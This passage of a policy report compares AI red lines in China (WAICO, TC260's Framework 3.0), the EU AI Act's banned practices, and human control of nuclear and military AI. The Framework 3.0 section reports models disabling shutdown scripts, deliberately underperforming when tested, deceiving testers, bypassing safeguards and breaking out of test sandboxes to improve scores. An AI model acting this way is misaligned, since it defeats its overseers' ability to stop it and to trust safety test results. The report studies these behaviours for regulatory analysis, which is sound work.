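The statement is not binding, because in a chair's statement the host sums up a meeting on its own responsibility, and governments need not sign it or vote on it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) records only that the statement "was issued", and does not list any country that endorsed it. Officials from more than 100 countries and international organisations attended, along with António Guterres. But Chinese media had the full text by early afternoon on the first day of the four-day conference,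 a few hours after the opening ceremony. Most of the discussions had not yet taken place, so phrases such as "the Conference recognized" can't describe their outcome.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China did obtain signatures on a different document, an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed it on 16 July, the day before the conference, and by November there were 38 founding members. China's legislature was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the organisation was not yet fully operational.

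WAICO has a safety aim but no obvious means of enforcing it. The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, includes "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions" among WAICO's objectives. It lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that the agreement creates only two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The agreement does not create an inspectorate or a court.

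Magliveras suggests that WAICO could still produce hard law by adopting binding principles and guidelines, which would not need a new treaty. But China has given prospective members reason to expect that WAICO will not use this power. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, assures governments that joining will not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on their AI development. It lists three priorities for the organisation: training and technical help for developing countries, matching countries that have AI resources with those that need them, and support for the United Nations. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, an analysis by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, concludes that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of distributing AI capabilities to states that lack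 them.

WAICO is also limited by its membership. The United States, every EU member state, Japan and South Korea are absent, according to an essay from Ludovika, the Hungarian public service university, so most of the companies that point 8 addresses are based outside the organisation. WAICO is most likely to influence safety through technical standards. If its members agreed on one test of whether an operator can stop an agent, and then refused to buy agents that failed it, developers elsewhere would have a commercial reason to pass. No such test or purchasing rule exists yet.

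### Loss of control in Framework 3.0

Inside China, the formula has become far more detailed. On 14 September 2026, TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The framework is explicitly linked to the diplomatic texts, since TC260 wrote the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative.

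TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as both a fault in a model and a danger to society. The fault is behaviour that departs from what people expect. To finish a task, a model may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, bypass its safeguards, deceive its testers or refuse a user's instructions. In industry reports cited by the committee, some models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Some broke out of an isolated test environment into real systems to improve their scores, much as OpenAI's agents had done a few weeks earlier. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety test results harder to trust.

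The wider danger is that AI as a whole might escape human control. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. It asks whether AI's speed and direction of development could exceed what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. One of its five governing principles is "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", under which it repeats Xi's sentence about the bottom line.

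Under the framework, developers and regulators should "strictly hold" the bottom line by taking "timely measures" against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, or human survival and development. The required response is the same whether the risk is to a consumer's rights or to human survival. TC260 does not state a level of danger at which a developer must stop. It grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and asks for safeguards to match. It also calls innovation and development the "first priority" and recommends sandboxes, controlled trials in which companies may make mistakes without the usual penalties.

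Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped write the framework, told CCTV News in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that detection would rely on companies assessing themselves, third parties verifying the results and regulators carrying out spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledged that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. Point 8 depends on the last of these, and spot checks are of little use if inspectors have no reliable test to run.

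### Which duties are enforceable

No court can punish a company just for ignoring Framework 3.0. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a CCTV interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the framework is guidance, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they examine a company, and companies that follow it may win more trust from customers. Regulators' use of the framework is probably the stronger reason to follow it. A Chinese AI company deals with the CAC repeatedly and needs its goodwill, so ignoring the regulator's yardstick would be imprudent even if it is lawful.

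China's central binding rules on AI are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Under them, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. Regulators can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Zheng (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a newspaper commentary on how China and the United States could cooperate to prevent loss of control over AI, lists model filing, testing, technical standards and content labelling as areas where China has regulatory experience.

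These duties have real consequences, but few of them concern control over the model. A technical document that TC260 issued in 2024 for the security assessments lists 31 risks, in groups such as content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The list does not include the risk that a model might resist being shut down. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Most red lines lack a numerical threshold like this.

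Suppose a Chinese company is testing a coding agent internally, and the agent rewrites the script meant to shut it down. This matches one of TC260's own examples, but the Interim Measures would not apply because they exclude research that the company has not offered to the public in China. If the agent had also broken into another firm's server, the law on computer intrusion might apply, though the lack of intent would complicate a prosecution. Once the company launched the agent as a public service, it would have to pass the assessment and file, and the CAC could suspend the service if something went wrong. The law is therefore weakest during internal testing, where the breakout that led to the Hugging Face breach began.

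The government is working to close part of this gap. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that officials are turning the general principles into concrete rules for agents that would let users keep the authority to decide what an agent does. These rules would restore something close to the user's rights of 2021, this time backed by a regulator.

### Humans as the "subject"

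Party theorists justify human control with a distinction from Marxist philosophy between the subject (*zhuti*), who knows and acts, and the object, which is known and acted upon. They argue that humans must remain the subject and that AI is an object, a tool. In June 2026, *Red Flag Manuscript*, a journal from the publisher of the party's main theory magazine, *Qiushi*, ran a set of essays on this theme, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). The editors called on readers to uphold the human position as subject.

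The contributors do not all mean the same thing by it. Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, argues that AI finds statistical patterns in data and has no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own, so people should stop talking about it as if it were a subject. He sees it as an instrument of production, like earlier machines, whose purpose is to free people from dull and dangerous work.

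Wang Xiaowei, another contributor, is more worried. People now hand over writing, translation and programming to models, and some turn to them for companionship. If technology can take over so many human abilities, Wang asks, how can people defend their position as subjects? Wang draws an answer from Marx, who treated machines as products of human knowledge and objected to capital using them to dominate workers. On this view, technology should return to the control of "associated producers" and society.

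These two arguments have very different consequences for a red line. If AI can never be a subject, as Yang holds, then people remain the subject however much they delegate, and nobody could break a rule requiring them to remain so. Wang's version can be broken, because people can gradually lose their position by depending on AI, even if no machine acquires a mind. Wang's argument is close to the concerns about human agency that UNESCO's text handles poorly, and it is a more useful basis for policy. Yang's argument also offers little help with the models in TC260's examples, because a program that disables its own shutdown script is a problem for its operator whether or not it has a mind.

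Officials also use *zhuti* in a plainer sense, to mean a party with legal or administrative responsibilities. The 2021 norms describe humans as the final *zhuti* of responsibility, and TC260 wants the relevant *zhuti*, such as developers, service providers and users, to have clear safety duties. The philosophical claim thus turns fairly easily into an administrative one, that someone must always be answerable. But Wang's appeal to control by society leaves open which humans should be in charge. In China the state usually exercises such control, and an individual user could have very little say over a system that is under human control in the official sense.

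### The warning in *Qiushi*

In November 2026 *Qiushi* itself published a much more alarming account, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warned that during an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even threaten human survival. This goes further than the Chair's Statement, which mentions "systemic risks" but not survival. A *Qiushi* essay is not law or government policy, but because of the journal's standing, a Chinese official can now raise the danger of extinction without departing from the party's language.

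Qing Yuan also gives several reasons why international rules have failed to keep up. Negotiations take years, while the technology changes in months. Governments agree on broad ideals but disagree about where to draw ethical red lines on issues such as autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data, so they keep discussing rules without adopting them. The essay also blames "individual countries", a common way of referring to the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs that destroy trust.

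*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website, proposes a surprisingly mild remedy for a danger of this size. It suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust through practical projects. This makes some sense, since rivals may be able to agree on these subjects even if they cannot agree on weapons. But cooperation on climate warnings does nothing directly to stop a model from escaping control, and the article gives no timetable for moving on to harder subjects.

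### A flexible slogan or a working rule

The same follow-up contains the best evidence for a sceptical reading. It calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross, and for AI to remain under human control. It also rejects "black-and-white" thinking, defends each state's right to choose a model of governance that suits its conditions, and supports giving industry room to experiment. A government that accepts all of this commits to having red lines but can still decide for itself where to draw them. Yao (2026), a scholar at Fudan University, makes a similar point about the Chair's Statement in an approving commentary, *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*. Yao writes that governance "cannot bind continually changing innovation with fixed, unchanging rules". That is a reasonable view of regulation, but it conflicts with the idea of a red line, which is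 a fixed rule.

Zheng accepts that the recent breakouts in tests are real and that developers need stronger controls on such behaviour, but argues that they do not justify halting all the research concerned, and that policymakers must also weigh the benefits lost by delaying useful AI. On this view, a government that holds to the bottom line must pay attention to catastrophe but is free to decide how much growth to give up for safety. When journalists asked about American calls for a slowdown in September 2026, the foreign ministry answered that China was committed to holding "the bottom line of security", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), a commitment compatible with almost any policy.

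Defenders of the formula can answer that China has acted on it. Companies must file their algorithms and pass assessments, the CAC can take a service offline, and TC260 has turned "loss of control" into a list of behaviours that engineers can look for. Many governments that endorsed more ambitious principles have none of these measures. The CAC can also intervene without proving that a company crossed a precisely worded line, so a vague bottom line may restrain Chinese companies more than a clear red line would restrain companies in a country with a weak regulator.

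The defence shows convincingly that China has built a system that can stop an AI service, but it is weaker on what the system is for. China has used the binding parts mainly to regulate models' output to the public, and has left most provisions on control over the models themselves as guidance. The formula also places no comparable restraint on the state, which sets the bottom line, interprets it and judges whether anyone has fallen below it. The gap between companies' duties and the official warnings would narrow considerably if TC260 added a shutdown test to the assessment, with a pass mark like the one it already applies to a model's answers, and the CAC refused to register a popular model that failed.

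## The European Union's list of banned AI practices

The European Union has put a list of red lines for AI into binding law, backed by fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. An earlier attempt to draw such lines, in 2018 and 2019, ended with the words "red lines" being removed from the text.

### The expert group of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. Two of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to propose what nobody in Europe should do with AI. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, lists some of the practices ruled out in Metzinger and Bergmann's workshops: research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and using disguised AI systems.

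The guidelines that the Commission published in April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Instead, they mention "tensions" between principles and say that developers should weigh these and document the result. Metzinger blamed the group's industry members for the omission. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, had got the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so this account of the removal comes only from members who wanted to keep the term.

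The group's make-up and procedure both favoured a softer text. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four philosophers. Klöver and Fanta included lobby associations and counted 26 industry members, half the group. Because the group aimed for consensus, a bloc of that size could stop almost anything without winning a vote. Pressure to cut text also came from academics. A section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people, shrank to a footnote after two academic members, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over it.

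Metzinger used "ethics washing" to mean organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He still thought the guidelines were better than anything in China or the United States. In a newspaper commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud" and wrote that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines.

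In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the group criticised that Commission's White Paper of February 2020, saying the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. But in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation with a list of prohibited practices. If companies had hoped that the ethics debate would replace legislation, it only delayed it by about two years.

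### Ten prohibited practices

The Commission proposed four bans, and the list grew to eight during negotiations. The sharpest dispute was over live facial recognition, which the European Parliament wanted to ban completely and national governments wanted to keep for the police. According to European Sources Online, negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The bans are in Article 5 (original text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) and have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December.

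| Prohibited practice | Main limits on the ban |
|---|---|
| Influencing people by subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | The technique must distort a decision and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | The same test of significant harm |
| Generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person (new in 2026) | Consent makes it lawful; a general-purpose provider with adequate safeguards does not breach the ban |
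| Generating child sexual abuse material (new in 2026) | Exempts lawful work such as criminal investigation; same rule on safeguards |
| Social scoring | Covers only scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
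| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Targeted collection falls outside |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Exempts medical and safety purposes; other settings fall outside |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Exempts labelling of lawfully acquired datasets and some police work |
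| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three permitted purposes, each with prior authorisation |

The Act reflects Metzinger and Bergmann's proposals to varying degrees. It defines and bans social scoring, and it bans facial recognition with exceptions. For AI that passes as human, it generally requires only that providers let people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons.

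Most of the bans apply to both sellers and users of a system. The ban on live identification covers only use, so companies may still sell the equipment, including to police forces that hold a permit.

The 2026 additions followed a scandal over Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. Users had generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through Parliament, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". The ban is outright for apps designed to undress people, but for a general assistant like Grok, a regulator has to establish that the images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical modification, and that the provider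 lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent them and correct reported misuse.

The European Union lists possible safeguards in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a regulation's articles. These safeguards include filters, training a model to refuse, and abuse detection, and the EU measures their adequacy against the state of the art. A provider's duty therefore gets stricter as the technology improves, without a new vote. The recitals also state that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. Users breach the ban only if they intend to make the forbidden material.

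### Live facial recognition by the police

Police in the EU generally may not identify people in public places by comparing their faces with a database in real time. The ban also covers live identification by other bodily features, such as gait, and it still applies if there is a short delay between filming and matching.

There are three exceptions. Police may search for missing persons and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for a suspect in a serious crime listed in an annex to the Act, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for that crime. A member state must first pass a law permitting such searches, and it may permit fewer of them or none.

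Suppose police want to use live facial recognition at a city's main railway station because a kidnapper is likely to take a child through it. If national law allows the search, the police must first assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They must then ask a judge, or an independent authority with binding powers, to authorise this use. The judge must find, on objective evidence, that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit its duration, its area and the people the police are looking for. In an emergency the police can switch the system on at once, but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, including the results. The police must notify two regulators of each use, and the Commission publishes yearly figures. The police could not use the system to catch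 pickpockets at the same station, because theft is not one of the offences for which the law allows it.

The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, but the cameras have to scan everyone's face to find that person. If 100,000 people pass through in a day and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000, it will produce about ten false alerts and at most a few correct ones. This is why the Act forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect that is based solely on the system's output. An officer has to check the match, but that check may be a formality, as may the signature of the welfare official who approves 99 recommendations in 100.

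This red line is also unusual because a red line is supposed to apply regardless of benefit, yet in three kinds of case a judge must weigh the benefit of using the system. In deciding whether to authorise a search, the judge must consider how serious and how likely the harm would be if the police did not use the system, and weigh that against the consequences of its use for everyone's rights. For all other police purposes, the ban applies however useful the cameras might be.

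The ban applies only to real-time use by law enforcement. It therefore doesn't cover a shop that scans its customers' faces, which is subject to data protection rules instead, or police who run the same software on recorded footage. The Act classifies such systems as "high-risk", which means they require safeguards but are not prohibited. The 2026 amendment postponed those safeguards from August 2026 to December 2027.

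The largest gap is that the entire Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes this as the clearest case of an exclusion that recurs across the countries it covers. If an intelligence service scanned the same station for a suspected terrorist, purely for national security, the AI Act would not require a judge's approval and the scan would not appear in the yearly figures, though national law might still restrict it. If a police force borrowed the system for an ordinary investigation, the Act would apply, but outsiders would struggle to find out that the police had used it.

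### Authorities, fines and cases so far

The Act gives enforcement mainly to national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks whether toys and machines are safe. Since July 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Grok belongs to at least the second group. The AI Office can enter business premises, question staff, order a company to give access to its AI system, and have a system withdrawn from the market. It can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding. National regulators still oversee live identification by the police.

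The maximum fine for breaching a ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €1.4 billion, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €35 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies. If a company obstructs the AI Office or ignores its orders, the Office can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. But each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a police force that broke the facial recognition rule might pay nothing.

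Regulators could not impose fines until August 2025, six months after the bans took effect, and some countries were still not ready to do so at the end of 2026. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the new ban on nudification, according to The Brussels Times. By 5 December that ban had been in force for three days, too short for a regulator to complete a case.

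Regulators had already pursued some of the same conduct under other laws. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs for a facial search engine, €30.5 million. Clearview responded that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X responded to the outcry by blocking Grok from undressing real people in images, months before there was an AI ban to enforce. The two cases suggest that the size of a fine matters less than whether the company has a business in Europe to protect, as X does and Clearview says it does not.

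### Do the exceptions hollow out the bans?

Digital rights groups, including the European Digital Rights network, campaigned for a complete ban on biometric mass surveillance and objected that the compromise gave police instructions for using live facial recognition lawfully. Academic lawyers have raised similar doubts about the list as a whole. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides Article 5 into absolute and relative bans and treats its reach as limited. In the twenty-jurisdiction study, the researchers classed 90% of the EU's prohibitions as conditional.

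Several of the limits in the table are easy to exploit. The ban on inferring emotions covers offices and schools but not police interviews or border posts, where people have less freedom to refuse. The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling, so a police force might escape it by adding one verifiable fact, such as a previous conviction, while still relying mainly on the profile. This ban also generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, as opposed to who will commit it.

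Defenders of the Act reply that courts can apply a narrow ban more easily than a broad one. Social scoring is their best example. UNESCO left the term undefined, but under Article 5 a judge can ask where the data came from and what happened to the person as a result. If a council moved a family down the housing list because of the parents' social media posts, it would be in breach because the data came from an unrelated context. A bank that refuses a loan to someone who defaulted on their last one is using related data, so it acts lawfully unless the refusal is disproportionate.

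The fines strengthen this reply, because a court will be reluctant to let a regulator fine a company 7% of its turnover for breaking a rule the company could not have understood. The new bans also restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, so the European Union defends them in the recitals as "closely tailored". A broader ban might not have survived a court challenge.

The ban on manipulation applies only if a technique "materially" distorts behaviour by "appreciably" impairing a person's ability to decide, in a way that causes "significant" harm. These qualifiers narrow the ban without giving judges a clear threshold for applying it. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises on its *Prohibited practices* page that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The Commission published guidelines on the bans two days after the bans took effect,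 but the guidelines are not binding.

The reply about courts also does not apply to the exclusion for national security, which keeps cases away from judges. It supports a definition of social scoring, a list of serious crimes and a test of consent, because each gives a court something to decide. It is a poor defence of leaving border guards out of the ban on emotion recognition, since a court could apply that ban at a border as easily as in an office. The critics are therefore right about some of the gaps, which are political choices about who should be bound by the rules, but they are less convincing when they object to having conditions at all.

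### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

The EU's list is part of a wider pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a paper by five researchers published in August 2026, compares the rules of 19 countries and the EU. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but significantly influences how people use the models, which excludes the United States and China. The sample includes France, Japan, India, Kenya, Peru and the United Arab Emirates.

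Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, working from the original texts and recording absences as results. They found 101 relevant instruments, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. They excluded defence and national security because so many of those rules are secret. The sample is not random, and the researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act, so the EU's good results partly reflect the method.

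Of the 127 prohibitions in the instruments, 90 forbid a use (such as making sexual images of children), 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. Only a fifth of the prohibitions on capabilities are in binding law, a far smaller share than for uses. None of the 127 specifies a level of dangerous capability at which it takes effect.

National rules contain little on the dangerous capabilities that dominate the international debate. The researchers found one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Loss of control is better covered, but in incompatible terms. Under ethics texts in the Emirates, AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously. An assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication, and Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical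 actions. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise not to proceed in certain circumstances. No two of these texts share a threshold, so negotiators would find little common ground beyond the concern itself.

The six areas on which the Global Call for AI Red Lines reports agreement cover only 43% of the prohibitions in the sample, or about 55. They leave out eight bans from Article 5, the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the sample, including those on scraping faces and on live identification by police. The campaign does, however, give mass surveillance as an example of a red line.

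Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% specify no way to detect a breach. Of the rest, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, identify an outside monitor. Absolute bans are the most likely to lack a mechanism (27 of 39 do) because they tend to be in criminal codes and ethics charters that depend on someone complaining. Conditional bans usually belong to a regulatory system that already has inspectors. This is another point in favour of the EU's style of drafting, although no text requires even the AI Office to monitor for breaches of a ban.

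The preference for prohibiting uses probably reflects the limits of governments' power as much as their principles. A country without a frontier developer cannot inspect a model during training or license the company that builds it, but it can punish people on its own territory for what they do with the finished model. However, such a ban can be enforced only after someone has misused the system.

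The EU's nudification ban partly overcomes this. It lets a regulator act against a provider before anyone has been harmed if testers can reproduce the forbidden images and the safeguards are inadequate, though it does not forbid the capability itself. Legislators could write a similar rule for biological weapons, forbidding companies to release a model if testers can repeatedly get detailed help from it. Testing would be harder because only a specialist can judge whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work, whereas anyone can recognise a nude image.

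## Human control over nuclear weapons and lethal force

The EU's AI Act excludes purely military AI, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. Governments have dealt with weapons separately, through summits and more than ten years of talks in Geneva. The United States and China have jointly put in writing only one sentence about human control of weapons, and it concerns nuclear weapons.

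### The sentence from Lima

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and called the statement a basic principle to build on.

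The Lima sentence covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, which comes after many other steps. Planners prepare attack options years in advance. Satellites and radars pick up what may be a launch, officers judge whether it is real, and a commander briefs the leader and may recommend a response. AI could do all of this work without breaching the sentence, as long as a person makes the final choice.

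The earlier links matter because people in them have prevented disasters. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signalled that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. He had no authority to launch anything, so a state could replace an officer in his post with software and still keep the promise made in Lima.

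Suppose an AI warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, while a real attack comes on one day in 100,000. Only about one alert in eleven would be real. A president who has heard that the system catches 99% of attacks might assume that nearly all its alerts are real, and would have perhaps half an hour to learn otherwise before any missiles arrived. The president would still control the decision, but would base it on a false belief.

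CCTV News relayed a September 2026 CNN story that US forces had nearly boarded a merchant ship they believed was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, officers rechecked the intelligence and found that an analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly covers warning and advice. A summit on military AI in Seoul adopted similar language in September 2024, but China did not endorse it. When a reporter asked what had changed in the two months since, Sullivan replied only that the United States and China now had an agreement they had lacked a year earlier. China may have objected to the broader wording or to a forum led by American allies.

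Neither side can check that the other complies. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program makes a decision. That depends on code and procedures inside some of each country's most secret systems, and opening those systems to a rival would show it how to attack them. An inspection would be out of date after the next software update, and inspectors could not tell how far an officer defers to the system's recommendation. The Lima sentence provided for no inspections or penalties, and Sullivan said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would honour it.

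The promise still has some value. Few leaders want to give away their most important decision, so the promise is easy to keep in normal times. A government is most tempted to break it when it fears a first strike would kill its leaders, because automatic retaliation would still deter the attacker. An official who opposes such a system can now cite a president's words against it.

### How states voted on nuclear command

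A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) went well beyond the Lima sentence. The resolution is not binding, but in it the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines under which AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself, and to tell other states voluntarily how they apply them.

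The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour. China is not among the listed opponents, so it must have abstained.

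The United States thus opposed a text that approvingly cites an American promise. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects this with a broader change in American policy. The United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". France and Britain did not oppose the general resolution, so they probably objected to the nuclear provisions themselves, which cover far more than the final decision and would have both countries publish doctrine that nuclear powers usually keep vague.

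### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Before the first meeting, in Beijing, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged Trump to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons and let experts from both sides start discussing AI in nuclear operations. The two leaders instead agreed to hold government talks on AI in general.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the outcomes of their September summit in Washington. The two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Human control is not on the list, although Xinhua reports that Xi told Trump during the talks that people must keep control of AI technology.

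The outcome of the November meeting, held in Shenzhen on the 19th, is less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview the next day, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). But in the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

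These are two different rules. A drone that picks out and kills one soldier has carried out a military decision but hardly a major military action, so only the first rule would forbid it to act alone. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima sentence, because an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved in the decision but does not control it.

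Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no such agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump mentions "super intelligence" only as a field for cooperation, alongside agriculture and energy. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

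| Point | American account | Chinese account | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Both leaders affirmed it | Both leaders affirmed it | Yes |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Agreed | Agreed | Yes |
| AI always under human control (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Bessent did not mention it | Xi called for it | Only as Xi's own position |
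| Humans involved in military decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Bessent said both leaders agreed | Absent | No |

Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since Xi's formula is broad enough to include military decisions. But as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A Chinese general could ignore it without contradicting anything China has published about the meeting. Xinhua reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could put the understanding in writing.

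### Two tiers for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Simple versions have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source. The operator chooses the area but not the particular radar.

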